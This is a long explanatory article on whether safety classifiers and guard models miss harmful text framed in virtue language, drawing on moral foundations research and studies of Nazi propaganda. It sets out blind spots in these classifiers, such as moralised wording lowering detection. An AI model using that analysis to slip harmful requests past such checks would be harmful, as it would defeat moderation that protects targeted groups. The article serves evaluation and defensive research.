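# Harmful content that borrows virtue language and how safety classifiers handle it

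## What virtue language is and how safety systems judge text

Virtue language is wording that praises a value or a good trait, such as care, loyalty, purity, duty or protection. Preachers, charities, football fans and army recruiters use it. So do people who incite hatred against a minority, recruit for violent movements or control a partner "for her own good". Websites and AI companies screen large amounts of text with software that estimates whether a post or request is harmful. This software could miss harmful text written in virtuous terms because the text contains no insult or threat. It could also block a harmless post about duty or purity because the post resembles a harmful one. Measuring either mistake requires careful definitions, since several things look like virtue language but aren't.

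### What virtue language is not

Vice language accuses someone of violating a value: betrayal, corruption, filth. The guide for people who label moral text in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) defines a virtue expression as one that communicates that "good should happen" and a vice expression as one that communicates that "bad should not happen". A speaker might support the same demand with praise ("loyal sons defend the village") or with an accusation ("traitors are selling the village"). The difference matters for detection because "traitor" and "filth" are also insults, which a classifier can react to, while "loyal" is not. It also matters for the evidence, since hateful posts tend to contain more vice terms than virtue terms.

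A polite or positive tone is separate from virtue language. A request can be courteous without praising any value, as in "Could you kindly send me her home address? Thank you so much!" Virtue language can also be rude, as in "Do your duty, you idiots," which praises duty.

Indirect wording is also easy to confuse with virtue language. "Somebody might pay the shopkeeper a visit" only hints at its aim and uses no moral vocabulary, while "it is our duty to drive the shopkeeper out" states its aim openly in moral terms. Explicitness, meaning how plainly a text states a harmful aim, can therefore vary while the moral wording stays the same. If an experimenter replaces a blunt threat with a vague appeal to honour, both explicitness and moral wording change, and either could explain a drop in detection.

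A claim of good purpose, such as "I'm a nurse and I need this for a training course", gives the speaker's reasons. It may be true, and it needs no virtue word. It overlaps with moralised framing, which presents an act or request as morally right or required. Moralised framing doesn't need virtue words either. "It would be wrong to let them stay" uses only the word "wrong", which Trager and colleagues class as "thin morality" because it names no particular value. The political theorist Jonathan Leader Maynard uses a narrower term, "virtuetalk", for presenting violence as proof of traits such as duty or loyalty.

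### Moral foundations and their word lists

Most research that counts moral words sorts them with moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph formulated in 2004. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) describes its main claims: people have several innate kinds of moral intuition, these work quickly and automatically, they can conflict, and each culture shapes them differently. The theory describes what people moralise about without ranking those concerns. It began with five foundations, and researchers later proposed adding liberty. The example words below for the original five come from the MFD 2.0 word list, as excerpted in *Secret Keepers* (2024). For liberty, the pair shown is the foundation's own name.

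| Foundation | Concern | Virtue word | Vice word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | protecting others from suffering | compassion | harm |
| Fairness | justice and honest exchange | justice | cheat |
| Loyalty | standing by one's group | allegiance | treason |
| Authority | respect for rank and tradition | respect | disobey |
| Purity (or sanctity) | keeping body and spirit clean | sacred | defiled |
| Liberty | freedom from domination | liberty | oppression |

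Some newer work splits fairness in two. Trager and colleagues label equality (similar outcomes for everyone) separately from proportionality (rewards in line with merit).

A dictionary method counts such words by splitting a text into words, looking each one up, and adding one to the tally of the matching foundation. In "it is our sacred duty to protect the village from traitors", a program with a suitable list would count one virtue word each for purity, authority and care, and one vice word for loyalty. Anyone can check the result by looking at the matched words, which partly explains the method's popularity.

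Scoring moral language with word lists has considerable weaknesses. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the three standard lists: the original MFD with nearly 600 words, MFD 2.0 with over 2,000, and the extended eMFD with about 3,200 weighted words. MFD and MFD 2.0 share only 281 words, and 89.5% of the eMFD's words appear in neither of the others. Two researchers using different lists could therefore reach different conclusions about the same posts. The paper also found entries that look like stereotypes, with "mother" counting towards care and "father" towards authority.

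A deeper problem is that word counts ignore context. Trager and colleagues point out that the "fairly" in "fairly universal protocol" has nothing to do with fairness. A fan who vows to support a team at "10-0 or 0-10" expresses loyalty without using any word on the list. Word counts also don't distinguish using virtue language from criticising it, so "They talk about purity to excuse cruelty" scores for purity even though its author is objecting to purity talk. The words are also weak evidence of what the speaker values. Earlier research that Trager and colleagues summarise compared people's Facebook posts with their questionnaire answers, and found that people who used more authority or loyalty words did not reliably care more about authority or loyalty.

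Trained models take the whole sentence into account. Nguyen and colleagues built Mformer by further training a language model on tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments that people had labelled by foundation, and it beat the word lists on several datasets. But Mformer merges virtue and vice, so praise of the sacred and disgust at the defiled get the same label. Fu and Rizoiu (2026) write in *Less Is Moral* that most detectors do this. Their own system, CHARM, scores the virtue and vice sides of five foundations separately, leaving out liberty because the available datasets label it inconsistently. Predicting ten labels is harder than predicting five, and on a multilingual set of tweets, CHARM's F1 score (an average of accuracy and completeness that runs from 0 to 1) was 0.59 for the merged foundations and 0.47 for the ten separate poles. If a study's detector merges the poles, a finding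 that harmful posts contain "more purity language" could mean more praise of the sacred, more disgust at the defiled, or both.

General language models can also do the labelling when asked, but how well they do depends heavily on what counts as a right answer. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) counted a post as containing a foundation if any annotator had marked it. By that standard, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 68% of the loyalty posts in a Twitter collection. A month later, *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) estimated how reliable each annotator was and inferred the most likely true labels. Against those labels, the same model missed about 20% of the loyalty posts in the same collection. Across all models and datasets, the models missed 19.4% on average, compared with 52.7% for the human annotators, though they also raised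 somewhat more false alarms (16.1% compared with 10.1%). Harm is at least as contestable as loyalty, so miss rates for harmful text deserve the same caution about whose labels set the standard.

### Four kinds of system

Counting the moral words in a text does not indicate whether it is dangerous. Four broad kinds of system make that judgement, and they differ in their inputs and outputs.

A toxicity classifier scores how rude, hateful or threatening a text looks. The best known is Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The tool gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and also scores attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and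 colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or study the tool and report that it ignores the speaker, the target, the rest of the conversation, and everything after the first 501 characters. They add that the score does not measure how severe or common the harm is.

The score leads to action only once somebody picks a cut-off. The Coral Project's comment software uses 0.8 by default, according to its *Toxic Comments* page. If a comment scores above that, the commenter gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, it goes to a human moderator.

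A courteous appeal to keep a minority out of town might fall outside Perspective's definition of toxicity. A low score would then be correct, but it would be useless as a measure of hate. Hartmann and colleagues found that many researchers use toxicity scores to measure hate without saying so. They also report that Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so nobody will be able to rerun the older experiments on it.

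Guard models are language models trained to label the inputs and outputs of an AI assistant. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical one, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3Guard receives a list of safety categories along with the dialogue. It labels the user's latest message or the assistant's reply as safe, controversial or unsafe, and names a category of harm where there is one. Operators can count "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). Neither mode is better in general. On one standard set of test prompts, the largest version's F1 score was 91.4 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode, while on another it was 68.8 and 81.3. The tests reflect different policies, and policies tend to differ on moral arguments for contested acts.

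Guard models can also be a poor fit for ordinary posts. An audit in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) lists the categories of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model. Most describe an assistant's output, such as "responses that enable, encourage, or endorse" violent crimes. A researcher who uses Llama Guard to classify a human extremist's speech about duty is applying that definition beyond the kind of text it describes.

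A general language model can instead apply a written policy, which a developer supplies along with the text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the release of a version specialised for this job. The model receives a set of numbered rules and the content to judge. As *LPG* (2026) formally defines the output, the model returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, the numbers of the broken rules. Many such models also write out their reasoning. The design in *LPG* makes the model analyse the intent behind the text before it considers the relevant rules, with special attention to role-play, hypothetical scenarios and indirect phrasing. A policy could state that a noble motive does not excuse a call for violence. If the system still lets such a call through, the fault may lie in the policy's wording or in the model's application of it, and a test should distinguish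 the two. Scores also need careful interpretation, because OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* counts an answer as correct only if the model gets every policy right at once, a much stricter standard than a single yes or no.

An AI assistant's own refusals are the last kind. The assistant takes in the conversation and any instructions from the company that deploys it, then produces a reply without a score or label, so a researcher has to decide afterwards whether the reply is a refusal. Qwen3Guard can help because it adds a line on whether a reply refused. Replies that help a little, or that answer a safer question, are hard to classify. A miss here means the assistant gives real help with a harmful request. The opposite mistake, over-refusal, happens when the assistant refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In a finished product, a guard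 model may block a message before it reaches the assistant, and an outside tester who sees only the final result may not know whether the guard model blocked the message or the assistant refused it.

### How to read an error rate

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that a system fails to flag. Recall is one minus that share. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system flags. The miss rate and the false-positive rate have different denominators, which matters a lot when harm is rare.

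Suppose a site has 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 (1%) are harmful, and its safety classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The classifier catches 900 harmful posts and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the 99,000 harmless posts, or 990. Although both rates seem excellent, more than half of the posts it flags are harmless.

Now suppose that 200 of the harmful posts make their case in moral terms, and that recall on those posts falls to 40% while the rest stay at 90%. The guard catches 80 of the 200 and 720 of the other 800. Overall recall slips from 90% to 80%, a modest decline on paper, yet a fifth of the harmful posts now account for 120 of the 200 misses. With only 50 moralised posts among the 1,000, overall recall would be 87.5% and the problem would be nearly invisible. (If all 1,000 were moralised, the guard would catch 400 and still wrongly flag 990.)

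A low overall false positive rate can likewise hide a higher rate for one kind of post. Suppose 5,000 of the harmless posts are sermons, charity appeals and the like, and the guard wrongly flags 5% of them, or 250. If it also flags 740 of the other 94,000 harmless posts, the overall rate is still 1%.

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold, the score above which the guard flags a post. Suppose this restores 90% recall on the 200 moralised posts but raises the false-positive rate to 4%. The guard then catches 100 more of those posts and wrongly flags 2,970 more harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether a flagged post is sent to a moderator, which takes some time, or deleted, which silences the person who wrote it.

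Researchers often report AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. AUC is useful for comparing systems whose scores run on different scales. However, it does not measure how many harmful posts a site will miss at the threshold it actually uses, and it does not account for how rare harm is. A system that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" gives a single point, so researchers cannot draw its full curve.

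### The four-cell comparison

To find out what moral wording does to a safety system, a tester needs harmful and harmless texts, each in a plain and a moralised version. These invented sentences are about housing:

| | Plain | Moralised |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Landlords here should turn away the foreign families. | Out of loyalty to our neighbours and care for our children, landlords here should turn away the foreign families. |
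| Harmless | Landlords here should rent to the foreign families. | Out of loyalty to our neighbours and care for our children, landlords here should rent to the foreign families. |

The top row shows whether moral wording raises the miss rate, and the bottom row shows whether it raises the false-positive rate. The right-hand column contains a contrast pair, two texts that share their wording but differ in what they do.

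All four cells are necessary because a change in one can have several explanations. A guard might flag 90% of plain harmful texts but 60% of moralised ones. If its flag rate on harmless texts also falls when they are moralised, from 5% to 1%, virtue words may be lowering every score, and a different threshold for moral text might recover much of the loss. If that rate rises from 5% to 15%, the guard is worse at telling harmful from harmless texts when both are moralised, and changing the threshold will not fix that.

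Developers already train guards on partial versions of this design. The makers of Qwen3Guard paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the model would not learn to treat "make" as a sign of danger. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes harmless training prompts that resemble a harmful one in topic, vocabulary or form and differ only in intent. Such pairs teach a model to separate harmful from harmless text with similar wording. Measuring the effect of moral wording also requires comparing texts that have the same aim, with and without virtue words.

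Even the housing sentences are an imperfect test. The moralised versions are longer, so a careful tester would add a third version padded to the same length with neutral text ("As we discussed at the meeting on Tuesday evening..."), and perhaps a fourth that is merely polite. A version with vice words, such as one about families who "defile" the town, would show whether accusation and praise have opposite effects. Padding cannot correct for a possible difference in harm, however. Telling landlords that loyalty demands discrimination may make them more likely to discriminate. If so, the moralised harmful sentence is more harmful than the plain one, and a system that gave both the same score would underrate it.

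## Theories of why people who do harm speak of virtue

The fullest theories of why people who do harm speak of virtue come from research on mass killing, which starts from the finding that most killers are ordinary people. In his doctoral thesis, *Ideologies and Mass Violence*, Leader Maynard (2014) reviews the usual explanations and finds that insanity, inborn cruelty and coercion account for few massacres. Many killers took part even though they had chances to avoid it. If they had ordinary consciences, they must have seen the killing as acceptable or even good, and the theories disagree about what moral language contributed to that view.

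### Six ways of justifying mass violence

Leader Maynard's article *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (2014) identifies six "justificatory mechanisms" that recur in very different regimes and make violence against civilians look right.

| Mechanism | How it presents the violence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation | The victims are less than human. | A Nazi doctor compared Jews to a gangrenous appendix. |
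| Guilt-attribution | The victims, usually as a whole group, committed crimes. | Hutu killers in Rwanda blamed all Tutsi for their "constant troubles". |
| Threat-construction | The victims are dangerous, so killing them is self-defence. | A Rwandan army memorandum warned of Tutsi who were "nostalgic for power". |
| Deagentification | Nobody really chose the violence, because history, nature or war made it unavoidable. | The Nazi official Martin Bormann spoke of adapting Germans to "the laws of nature". |
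| Virtuetalk | Killing shows the killer's good character. | A Nazi police manual praised men who acted "ruthlessly and mercilessly". |
| Future-bias | Vast but uncertain future benefits outweigh the deaths. | A Soviet citizen recalled being "ready for any sacrifice" to build communism. |

Scholars had studied dehumanisation, guilt-attribution and threat-construction at length, all of which describe the victims, but had mostly neglected deagentification, virtuetalk and future-bias, which describe the killers and their situation. Hate-detection software is likely to miss these too, since virtuetalk can leave out the victims altogether.

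Each mechanism can give someone a motive to kill, make killing seem permissible to someone who has another motive, or help a killer live with the act afterwards. Rationalising a killing afterwards also affects later ones, because mass killers kill repeatedly and a man who has come to accept one shooting is readier to carry out the next.

Leader Maynard calls the list illustrative and bases it on historical studies and documents. The three case studies in his thesis (Nazi atrocities, Stalinist repression and the Allied bombing of cities) all involve mass killing, so they can't show how often the same talk doesn't lead to it. He also describes ordinary politics as saturated with ideas of virtue and vice. Virtuetalk alone is therefore poor evidence of coming violence.

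### Virtuetalk in detail

One of the three functions Leader Maynard identifies in virtuetalk is euphemism. An order to act "promptly and with determination" is less disturbing to hear than an order to shoot people. He thinks scholars can overstate this function, because some killers describe their brutality openly and with pride.

He puts more weight on how virtuetalk ties killing to values that people already respect, so that refusing to kill looks like a character flaw instead of a moral objection. Former members of the Einsatzgruppen, the Nazi mobile killing squads, testified that a man who refused risked being shamed for "cowardice". Finally, virtuetalk can make the values themselves harsher. "Merciless" became a term of approval in Nazi orders, and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia recommended "seething hatred" towards class enemies.

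Nazi talk of virtue drew on two groups of virtues, duty and hardness. The duty group included loyalty, obedience and service, as in the SS motto "Loyalty is my Honour". Leader Maynard argues that "duty" is useful to a propagandist because it conveys strong approval without specifying what the duty is or whom it is owed to. The Nazi welfare association redefined charity as something owed only to "racially pure" and healthy Germans. But when Hitler opened the regime's Winter Aid charity appeal in 1935, he asked Germans to make sacrifices for their national "community", which would read as a request for generosity to anyone who saw only the appeal.

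The hardness group praised toughness and ruthlessness. These qualities don't fit easily into any of the six moral foundations, so a detector trained on those categories may overlook them. Praise of hardness came with its reverse, which Leader Maynard calls "vicetalk". Speakers mocked compassion as weakness or sentimentality, and their targets were hesitant members of their own side.

Nazis also gave words of care a new meaning. After the Kristallnacht pogrom of 1938, a regional newspaper berated people who had helped Jews and called the eradication of Jews the "only one true humanity". In 1941 an SS officer wrote to Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, suggesting that killing Jews who were unfit for work might be "the most humanitarian solution", since they would otherwise starve. Both texts state a lethal aim plainly and use words of care to present it as moral.

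### Dangerous speech

Susan Benesch found similar material when she compared what leaders had said in the months and years before violence broke out. She founded the Dangerous Speech Project, whose practical guide defines dangerous speech as any expression that can raise the risk that its audience will condone or commit violence against another group. Speech can meet this definition without expressing hatred, and the guide stresses that it often works through fear.

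An analyst judges a message by considering its content, the speaker, the audience, the social and historical context, and the medium. Only an inflammatory message and a susceptible audience are always necessary. The guide lists five "hallmarks" of such messages: dehumanisation, claims that the other group is planning an attack, threats to the in-group's integrity or purity, alleged attacks on its women and girls, and doubts about members' loyalty. The guide does not list virtuetalk separately, but the Dangerous Speech Project's website notes that some dangerous speech never refers directly to the target group. It may instead praise "good, virtuous in-group members" for hating the other group, for example.

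Leader Maynard and Benesch (2016), in *Dangerous Speech and Dangerous Ideology*, combined their separate work into one model for monitoring the risk of atrocities. As Marques (2019) summarises it in *Beasts in human form*, the model takes the features of the message from Leader Maynard's six mechanisms, with deagentification appearing as "destruction of alternatives", and adds the speaker, the audience in its historical setting and the means of spreading the message. Marques, a philosopher of language, hypothesises that moral wording has such force because moral claims express attitudes that move people to act, bind together those who accept them, and give people who accept them in conversation reasons to do their part later. On this account, a listener who lets "loyal people don't rent to them" pass has accepted a reason to act as well as a description.

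There is evidence that broadcasts of this kind can increase killing. A historian quoted by Leader Maynard says that the Rwandan radio station RTLM gave instructions that were on the surface about vigilance and self-defence but were in reality calls to murder. Marques cites a statistical study by David Yanagizawa-Drott, which found 65–77% more killings in villages that received RTLM's signal than in villages that did not. The study measures the effect of the broadcasts as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of praising vigilance from the effects of accusing Tutsi or giving practical instructions.

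### Moral disengagement

In the psychologist Albert Bandura's account, people judge their own conduct against their standards and feel self-respect or self-condemnation accordingly. The prospect of condemning themselves usually keeps them from violating those standards. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes how people switch off this restraint for particular acts while keeping their general standards.

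People who do harm can see the act itself as good, deny that they are responsible for it, ignore or play down its consequences, or dehumanise and blame the victims. Moral language matters most in the first of these, where Bandura distinguishes three practices.

In moral justification, people present harm as serving a worthy purpose. Bandura's main example is the soldier. He argues that military training turns peaceable people into fighters by changing how they see killing, without changing their personalities or moral standards. They come to see killing as a way to defend cherished values or save others from oppression.

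Euphemistic labelling gives the act a harmless name, such as "servicing the target" for bombing. Bandura cites a 1975 experiment by Edward Diener and others in which people behaved more cruelly when the researchers described aggressive acts in sanitised terms than when they called them aggression. Most euphemisms contain no virtue words, but some do. One of Bandura's examples is a US senator who described capital punishment as society's recognition of "the sanctity of human life".

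Advantageous comparison sets the act beside something worse. A bombing campaign may look benevolent next to the enslavement it will supposedly prevent.

Bandura writes that people ordinarily do not engage in harmful conduct until they have justified it "to themselves", so he is not describing simple lying. Once harm has a high moral purpose, people can approve of themselves for doing it and take pride in doing it well, rather than merely feel no guilt.

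### Violence as a moral duty

In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that most violence is itself "the exercise of moral rights and obligations". They reject the idea that people usually have to get around their morality to be violent. In their account, people hurt or kill to create, protect, repair, end or mourn relationships, because they feel that the relationship requires it. A father who beats a disobedient son, on this view, believes he is doing what a father should.

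Fiske and Rai extend the claim to mass killing in a later chapter of *Virtuous Violence*, which describes twentieth-century ethnic cleansing as driven by a feeling that mixing peoples is evil and disgusting. Bandura would treat talk of purifying the nation as a way of making murder acceptable to people whose standards forbid it, whereas Fiske and Rai see the wish to purify as the moral motive for the murder. In his foreword to the book, Steven Pinker endorses the general point that most perpetrators believe they are serving a higher good.

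A review in Times Higher Education objected that Fiske and Rai's book lumps a vast range of practices together as virtuous violence. The objection has force because their definition covers violence that people feel is "condoned" or "legitimate" as well as violence they feel is admired. Someone who thinks an act is allowed may still do it for money. Leader Maynard (2015), in *Preventing Mass Atrocities*, distinguishes these cases. He accepts evidence that many killers in the Yugoslav wars were motivated by loot, but argues that nationalist ideas made violence seem morally acceptable to them. It is hard to say what evidence could refute a theory that counts such men as morally motivated.

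### What the theories predict about texts

The disagreement affects what readers and classifiers should look for in harmful texts. If moral words help people get around a standard that forbids the act, those words should appear with other signs of evasion, such as euphemism, passive phrasing, denial of choice and silence about suffering. An invented report might read, "Protective measures in the valley were necessary and are now complete." If moral words express the writer's actual motive, the writer has no reason to hide the harm and may dwell on it, as in "We made them suffer for what they did to our sisters, and we were right to."

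The two accounts also suggest different pictures of the victims. A writer who is quieting a conscience has reason to present the victims as things that feel little. Someone who is punishing them needs them to have chosen to do wrong and to be able to feel the punishment. Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, cite a 2017 paper by Rai and others whose title says that dehumanisation "increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence". That would fit the idea that people need to stop seeing others as human to hurt them for gain, but not to hurt them out of moral conviction.

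But many sentences fit both theories. Someone who says "It is our duty to protect our children from them" could be quieting their conscience or expressing what it tells them. Blaming the victims is consistent with both theories too, since Bandura includes blame among the ways of disengaging. The words around a virtue term may favour one reading, but the term alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

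### A test on Nazi propaganda

Landry and colleagues tested one part of the disengagement theory on Nazi propaganda from November 1927 to April 1945. They reasoned that if dehumanisation helps to remove moral restraint, propagandists should have attributed fewer mental states to Jews as the Holocaust approached, and that if it matters little, there should be no consistent trend.

The researchers used English translations from the German Propaganda Archive. One researcher, who did not know the research questions when the work began, extracted every passage that referred to Jews, a total of 57,011 words from 140 items. The same researcher took passages about other subjects from the same items, where enough text remained, as a control. The researchers then used a list of 326 mental-state terms to calculate the share of such words in each month's text. Some terms concern agency, the capacity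 to think and intend ("plan"), and others concern experience, the capacity to feel ("hurt", "enjoy"). They fitted a trend before and after July 1941, when German forces began murdering Jewish civilians indiscriminately.

Before that date, experience words became less common in the passages about Jews, while agency words showed no significant trend. Both kinds became more common in the control passages, so the fall in experience words doesn't look like a general change in the propaganda's style. It also doesn't look like a by-product of growing hostility, since negative emotion words showed no trend over the same years. The disengagement theory predicts this fall.

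After July 1941, agency words jumped in the passages about Jews, and words such as "plans", "evil" and "sadistic" appeared more often. The researchers suggest that propagandists had begun to demonise Jews by portraying them as both cunning and morally subhuman. However, agency words jumped by almost the same amount in the control passages, so the jump is weak evidence of a change in how propagandists portrayed Jews in particular. The two sets diverged only afterwards, when agency words tended to rise in the passages about Jews and fell in the control passages. The change of trend in the passages about Jews narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064).

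The evidence for the earlier decline is stronger but still limited. Only 58 of the 210 months had the 100 words needed for analysis, and 81% of the months before the Holocaust were missing, compared with 44% afterwards. The archive isn't a representative sample of Nazi propaganda. Only one person extracted passages, so the researchers couldn't check whether a second reader would have chosen the same ones. They describe many of the effects as small and did not correct for the number of tests they ran, so they call the results suggestive. Word counts also don't show whose mind a word describes. In "We feel the Jewish threat", for example, "feel" would count as an experience word even though it describes what Germans feel.

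Even a perfect version of this study would test only dehumanisation, not whether talk of "duty" and "loyalty" silenced anyone's conscience. Changes in published propaganda also can't show what happened in its readers' minds. The pattern after 1941 doesn't clearly favour either theory. A believer in just punishment would describe victims as enemies who plot and hate, but the researchers connect the same pattern with Bandura's idea of blaming the victim.

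### Borrowed words and sincere ones

Someone who uses virtue language in harmful content may not mean it, may have talked himself into believing it, as Bandura describes, or may have believed it all along, as Fiske and Rai suppose. The word "borrows" suggests the first case, and also that the language belongs to decent people.

Private writing is the best evidence against the theory that virtue language is simply deceit. Leader Maynard points to soldiers' letters and to the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. In December 1941 Goebbels wrote in his diary that Hitler had the "necessary hardness" to deal with the Jews, and praised him for resisting "bourgeois sentimentality". His published articles dismissed pity in much the same way. In October 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told an audience of mostly senior SS officers that they had destroyed the Jews out of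 "love for our people". He also said that most of them knew what a thousand corpses looked like, so he wasn't using the language of virtue to hide the killing from them.

Goebbels's diary and Himmler's remarks to his subordinates don't prove that either man sincerely believed what he said. Goebbels may have written with later readers in mind, and Himmler may have spoken to steady his men. A diary full of duty and hardness is also what one would expect from a man persuading himself. Private writing can be evidence against deceit, but it can't easily show whether the writer believed something from the start or talked himself into it. Counts of moral words in Nazi speeches are weaker evidence still, since a cynic and a believer could give the same speech.

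One person may also sincerely believe the same words that another uses for advantage. Leader Maynard describes leaders in the Yugoslav wars who exploited nationalist talk to win support and discredit moderates, while parts of it shaped what their followers believed. Such manipulation works only if the audience cares about loyalty or protection. This is a good reason to accept Prade-Weiss's argument in *Beyond denial* (2023) that dismissing justifications of mass violence as empty pretexts makes their social function harder to understand. Sincerity can be uncertain outside politics too. A man who restricts his wife's life in the name of protecting her may fully believe that he is protecting her, as in what psychologists call benevolent sexism.

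A moderation classifier often doesn't need to decide whether an author is sincere. If a post urges landlords to turn away foreign families out of loyalty to the neighbours, the families may lose a home whether or not its author feels any loyalty. The Dangerous Speech Project observes in its guide that many people pass on frightening messages because they are genuinely afraid, with no wish to incite violence. Their sincerity may affect how much blame they deserve, but it doesn't make the message safer, and it may help the message spread. The classifier does need to establish whether the author endorses the words. A historian who quotes Himmler doesn't endorse his words, whether or not Himmler believed them.

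A speaker's sincerity matters more for predicting what they will do than for moderating what they say. A moderator can decide whether to remove a call for violence without knowing if the speaker means it. Ebner and Whitehouse (2026), in *Mapping threats from terrorists and tyrants*, propose large-scale computer analysis of leaders' language as an early warning of mass violence. Many authoritarian leaders make threats only to intimidate, so such a system has to distinguish bluffs from commitments.

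Missing information about the audience is the greater handicap for that moderator. The Dangerous Speech Project holds that nobody can compile a list of dangerous words, because the same words may be harmless in one setting and inflammatory in another. "Be vigilant and protect your families" is ordinary advice after a run of burglaries. The same sentence may be a call to attack when it is broadcast to armed men who have heard for months that their neighbours are plotting to kill them. A classifier that receives only the sentence would have to give both uses the same score.

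## Moral words in hateful and extremist texts

Leader Maynard chose his examples of virtuetalk to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how much hateful writing praises virtues and how much accuses the victims of vice. Several research teams have tried to measure this by scoring or labelling large collections of text. Most of the moral vocabulary they found in hateful posts is accusatory. Praise is clearer in propaganda and recruitment material, where speakers address their own side.

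### Nazi propaganda, slurs and Gab posts

The broadest study, *The (moral) language of hate* (Kennedy, Golazizian and colleagues, 2023), looked for moral language in three very different kinds of hateful text. The researchers began with 264 Nazi speeches and articles from 1933 to 1945, from the same archive of translations that Landry and colleagues used, and added Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. They sorted the sentences by whom they mentioned. In the speeches and articles, 5,189 sentences referred only to Germans and 2,918 only to Jews. They discarded sentences that mentioned both groups and kept those that mentioned neither for comparison.

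Instead of counting moral words, they measured how close each sentence was in meaning to a list of them. The method relies on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from a huge body of text (here, Wikipedia) so that words with similar surroundings get similar numbers. The researchers averaged the embeddings of all the words in a sentence to get one vector, s, and did the same for the words on a foundation's list to get another, d. The sentence's score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

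score = (s · d) / (|s| |d|)

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. A sentence can therefore score high on loyalty without containing any word on the loyalty list. To check the scores, trained coders labelled 1,000 passages by hand, and their labels correlated with the scores for every foundation.

Sentences about Germans scored higher than sentences about Jews on authority (by 0.25 standard deviations), care (0.23), fairness (0.21) and loyalty (0.16). Sentences about Jews scored higher on purity (0.11). These differences are small, though all are statistically significant, as even small differences often are in samples of thousands of sentences. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random sentence about Germans would score higher on authority than a random sentence about Jews about 57% of the time, compared with 50%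 by chance. For purity, the sentence about Jews would score higher about 53% of the time.

These figures can't show that the Nazis praised virtue, because Kennedy and colleagues merged each foundation's virtue and vice lists before scoring. Of the three German-related sentences that scored highest on loyalty, one is a promise to remain Hitler's "most obedient and loyal followers" and another is a complaint that England's prime minister had called Hitler a traitor. Separate lists might not have fixed this entirely, because "loyal" and "traitor" appear in similar contexts and so tend to have similar embeddings.

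The scores also don't reflect who is speaking. One of the highest-scoring fairness sentences about Jews includes a demand for "legal guarantees against any form of discrimination", and one of the highest-scoring care sentences includes the claim that Jews "have never done us any harm". Nazi propagandists were presumably quoting or mocking these views. Kennedy and colleagues read the highest-scoring sentences and found that purity language about Jews consisted mostly of comparisons with animals and claims of moral and spiritual failure. Sentences about Germans included praise of justice, obedience and commitment to the group. These findings fit Leader Maynard's account of virtuetalk better than the scores do, but they come from only a handful of sentences.

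The Nazi texts scored higher on all five foundations than Wikipedia sentences on related subjects, and generally lower than the King James Bible. But an encyclopedia is a weak comparison for a political speech. Speeches by democratic politicians of the 1930s would have better shown whether the Nazis moralised unusually often.

In the second part of the study, Kennedy and colleagues took slurs in 25 languages from a commercial database and measured how close each slur's embedding was to the embeddings of moral words. They used only vice words, four for each foundation, so a slur described as "close to loyalty" is close to words about betrayal.

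The paper is inconsistent about which moral foundation's words are closest to slurs. Its results section reports that slurs were significantly closer to purity words than to words for any other foundation, but its abstract and discussion name loyalty instead. A separate analysis by type of target supports loyalty, at least for slurs about nationality, religion and sexual orientation. The pattern also varies a lot by language. Slurs in Arabic, English, German, Persian and Russian were close to the loyalty words, while slurs in Hindi, Japanese and Korean were not. This part of the study is a weak basis for a general rule about loyalty or purity.

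The third part of the paper used posts from Gab, a social network with many far-right users and very little moderation. At least three annotators labelled each of 27,655 posts for moral content and for two kinds of hate: attacks on a group's human dignity ("human degradation") and calls for violence. The researchers trained language models on these labels, then used the models to label millions of other posts. (The paper's overview gives the number as 5,937,000, but its methods section gives 4,234,535 posts from 59,544 users.) They then estimated how strongly each moral label predicted each kind of hate, holding the other moral labels constant and allowing for differences between users.

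| Vice label on the post | Odds ratio for human degradation | Odds ratio for a call for violence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (care) | 3.3 | 53.4 |
| Cheating (fairness) | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Betrayal (loyalty) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Subversion (authority) | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Degradation (purity) | 14.1 | 1.4 |

In Kennedy and colleagues' model, a typical user's post has a 3.4% chance of containing degrading language if it has none of the five vice labels, and about a 33% chance if it has only the purity label. The chance is about ten times as high, although they write that a post with purity language is "14 times more likely" to attack human dignity. The 14 is a ratio of odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

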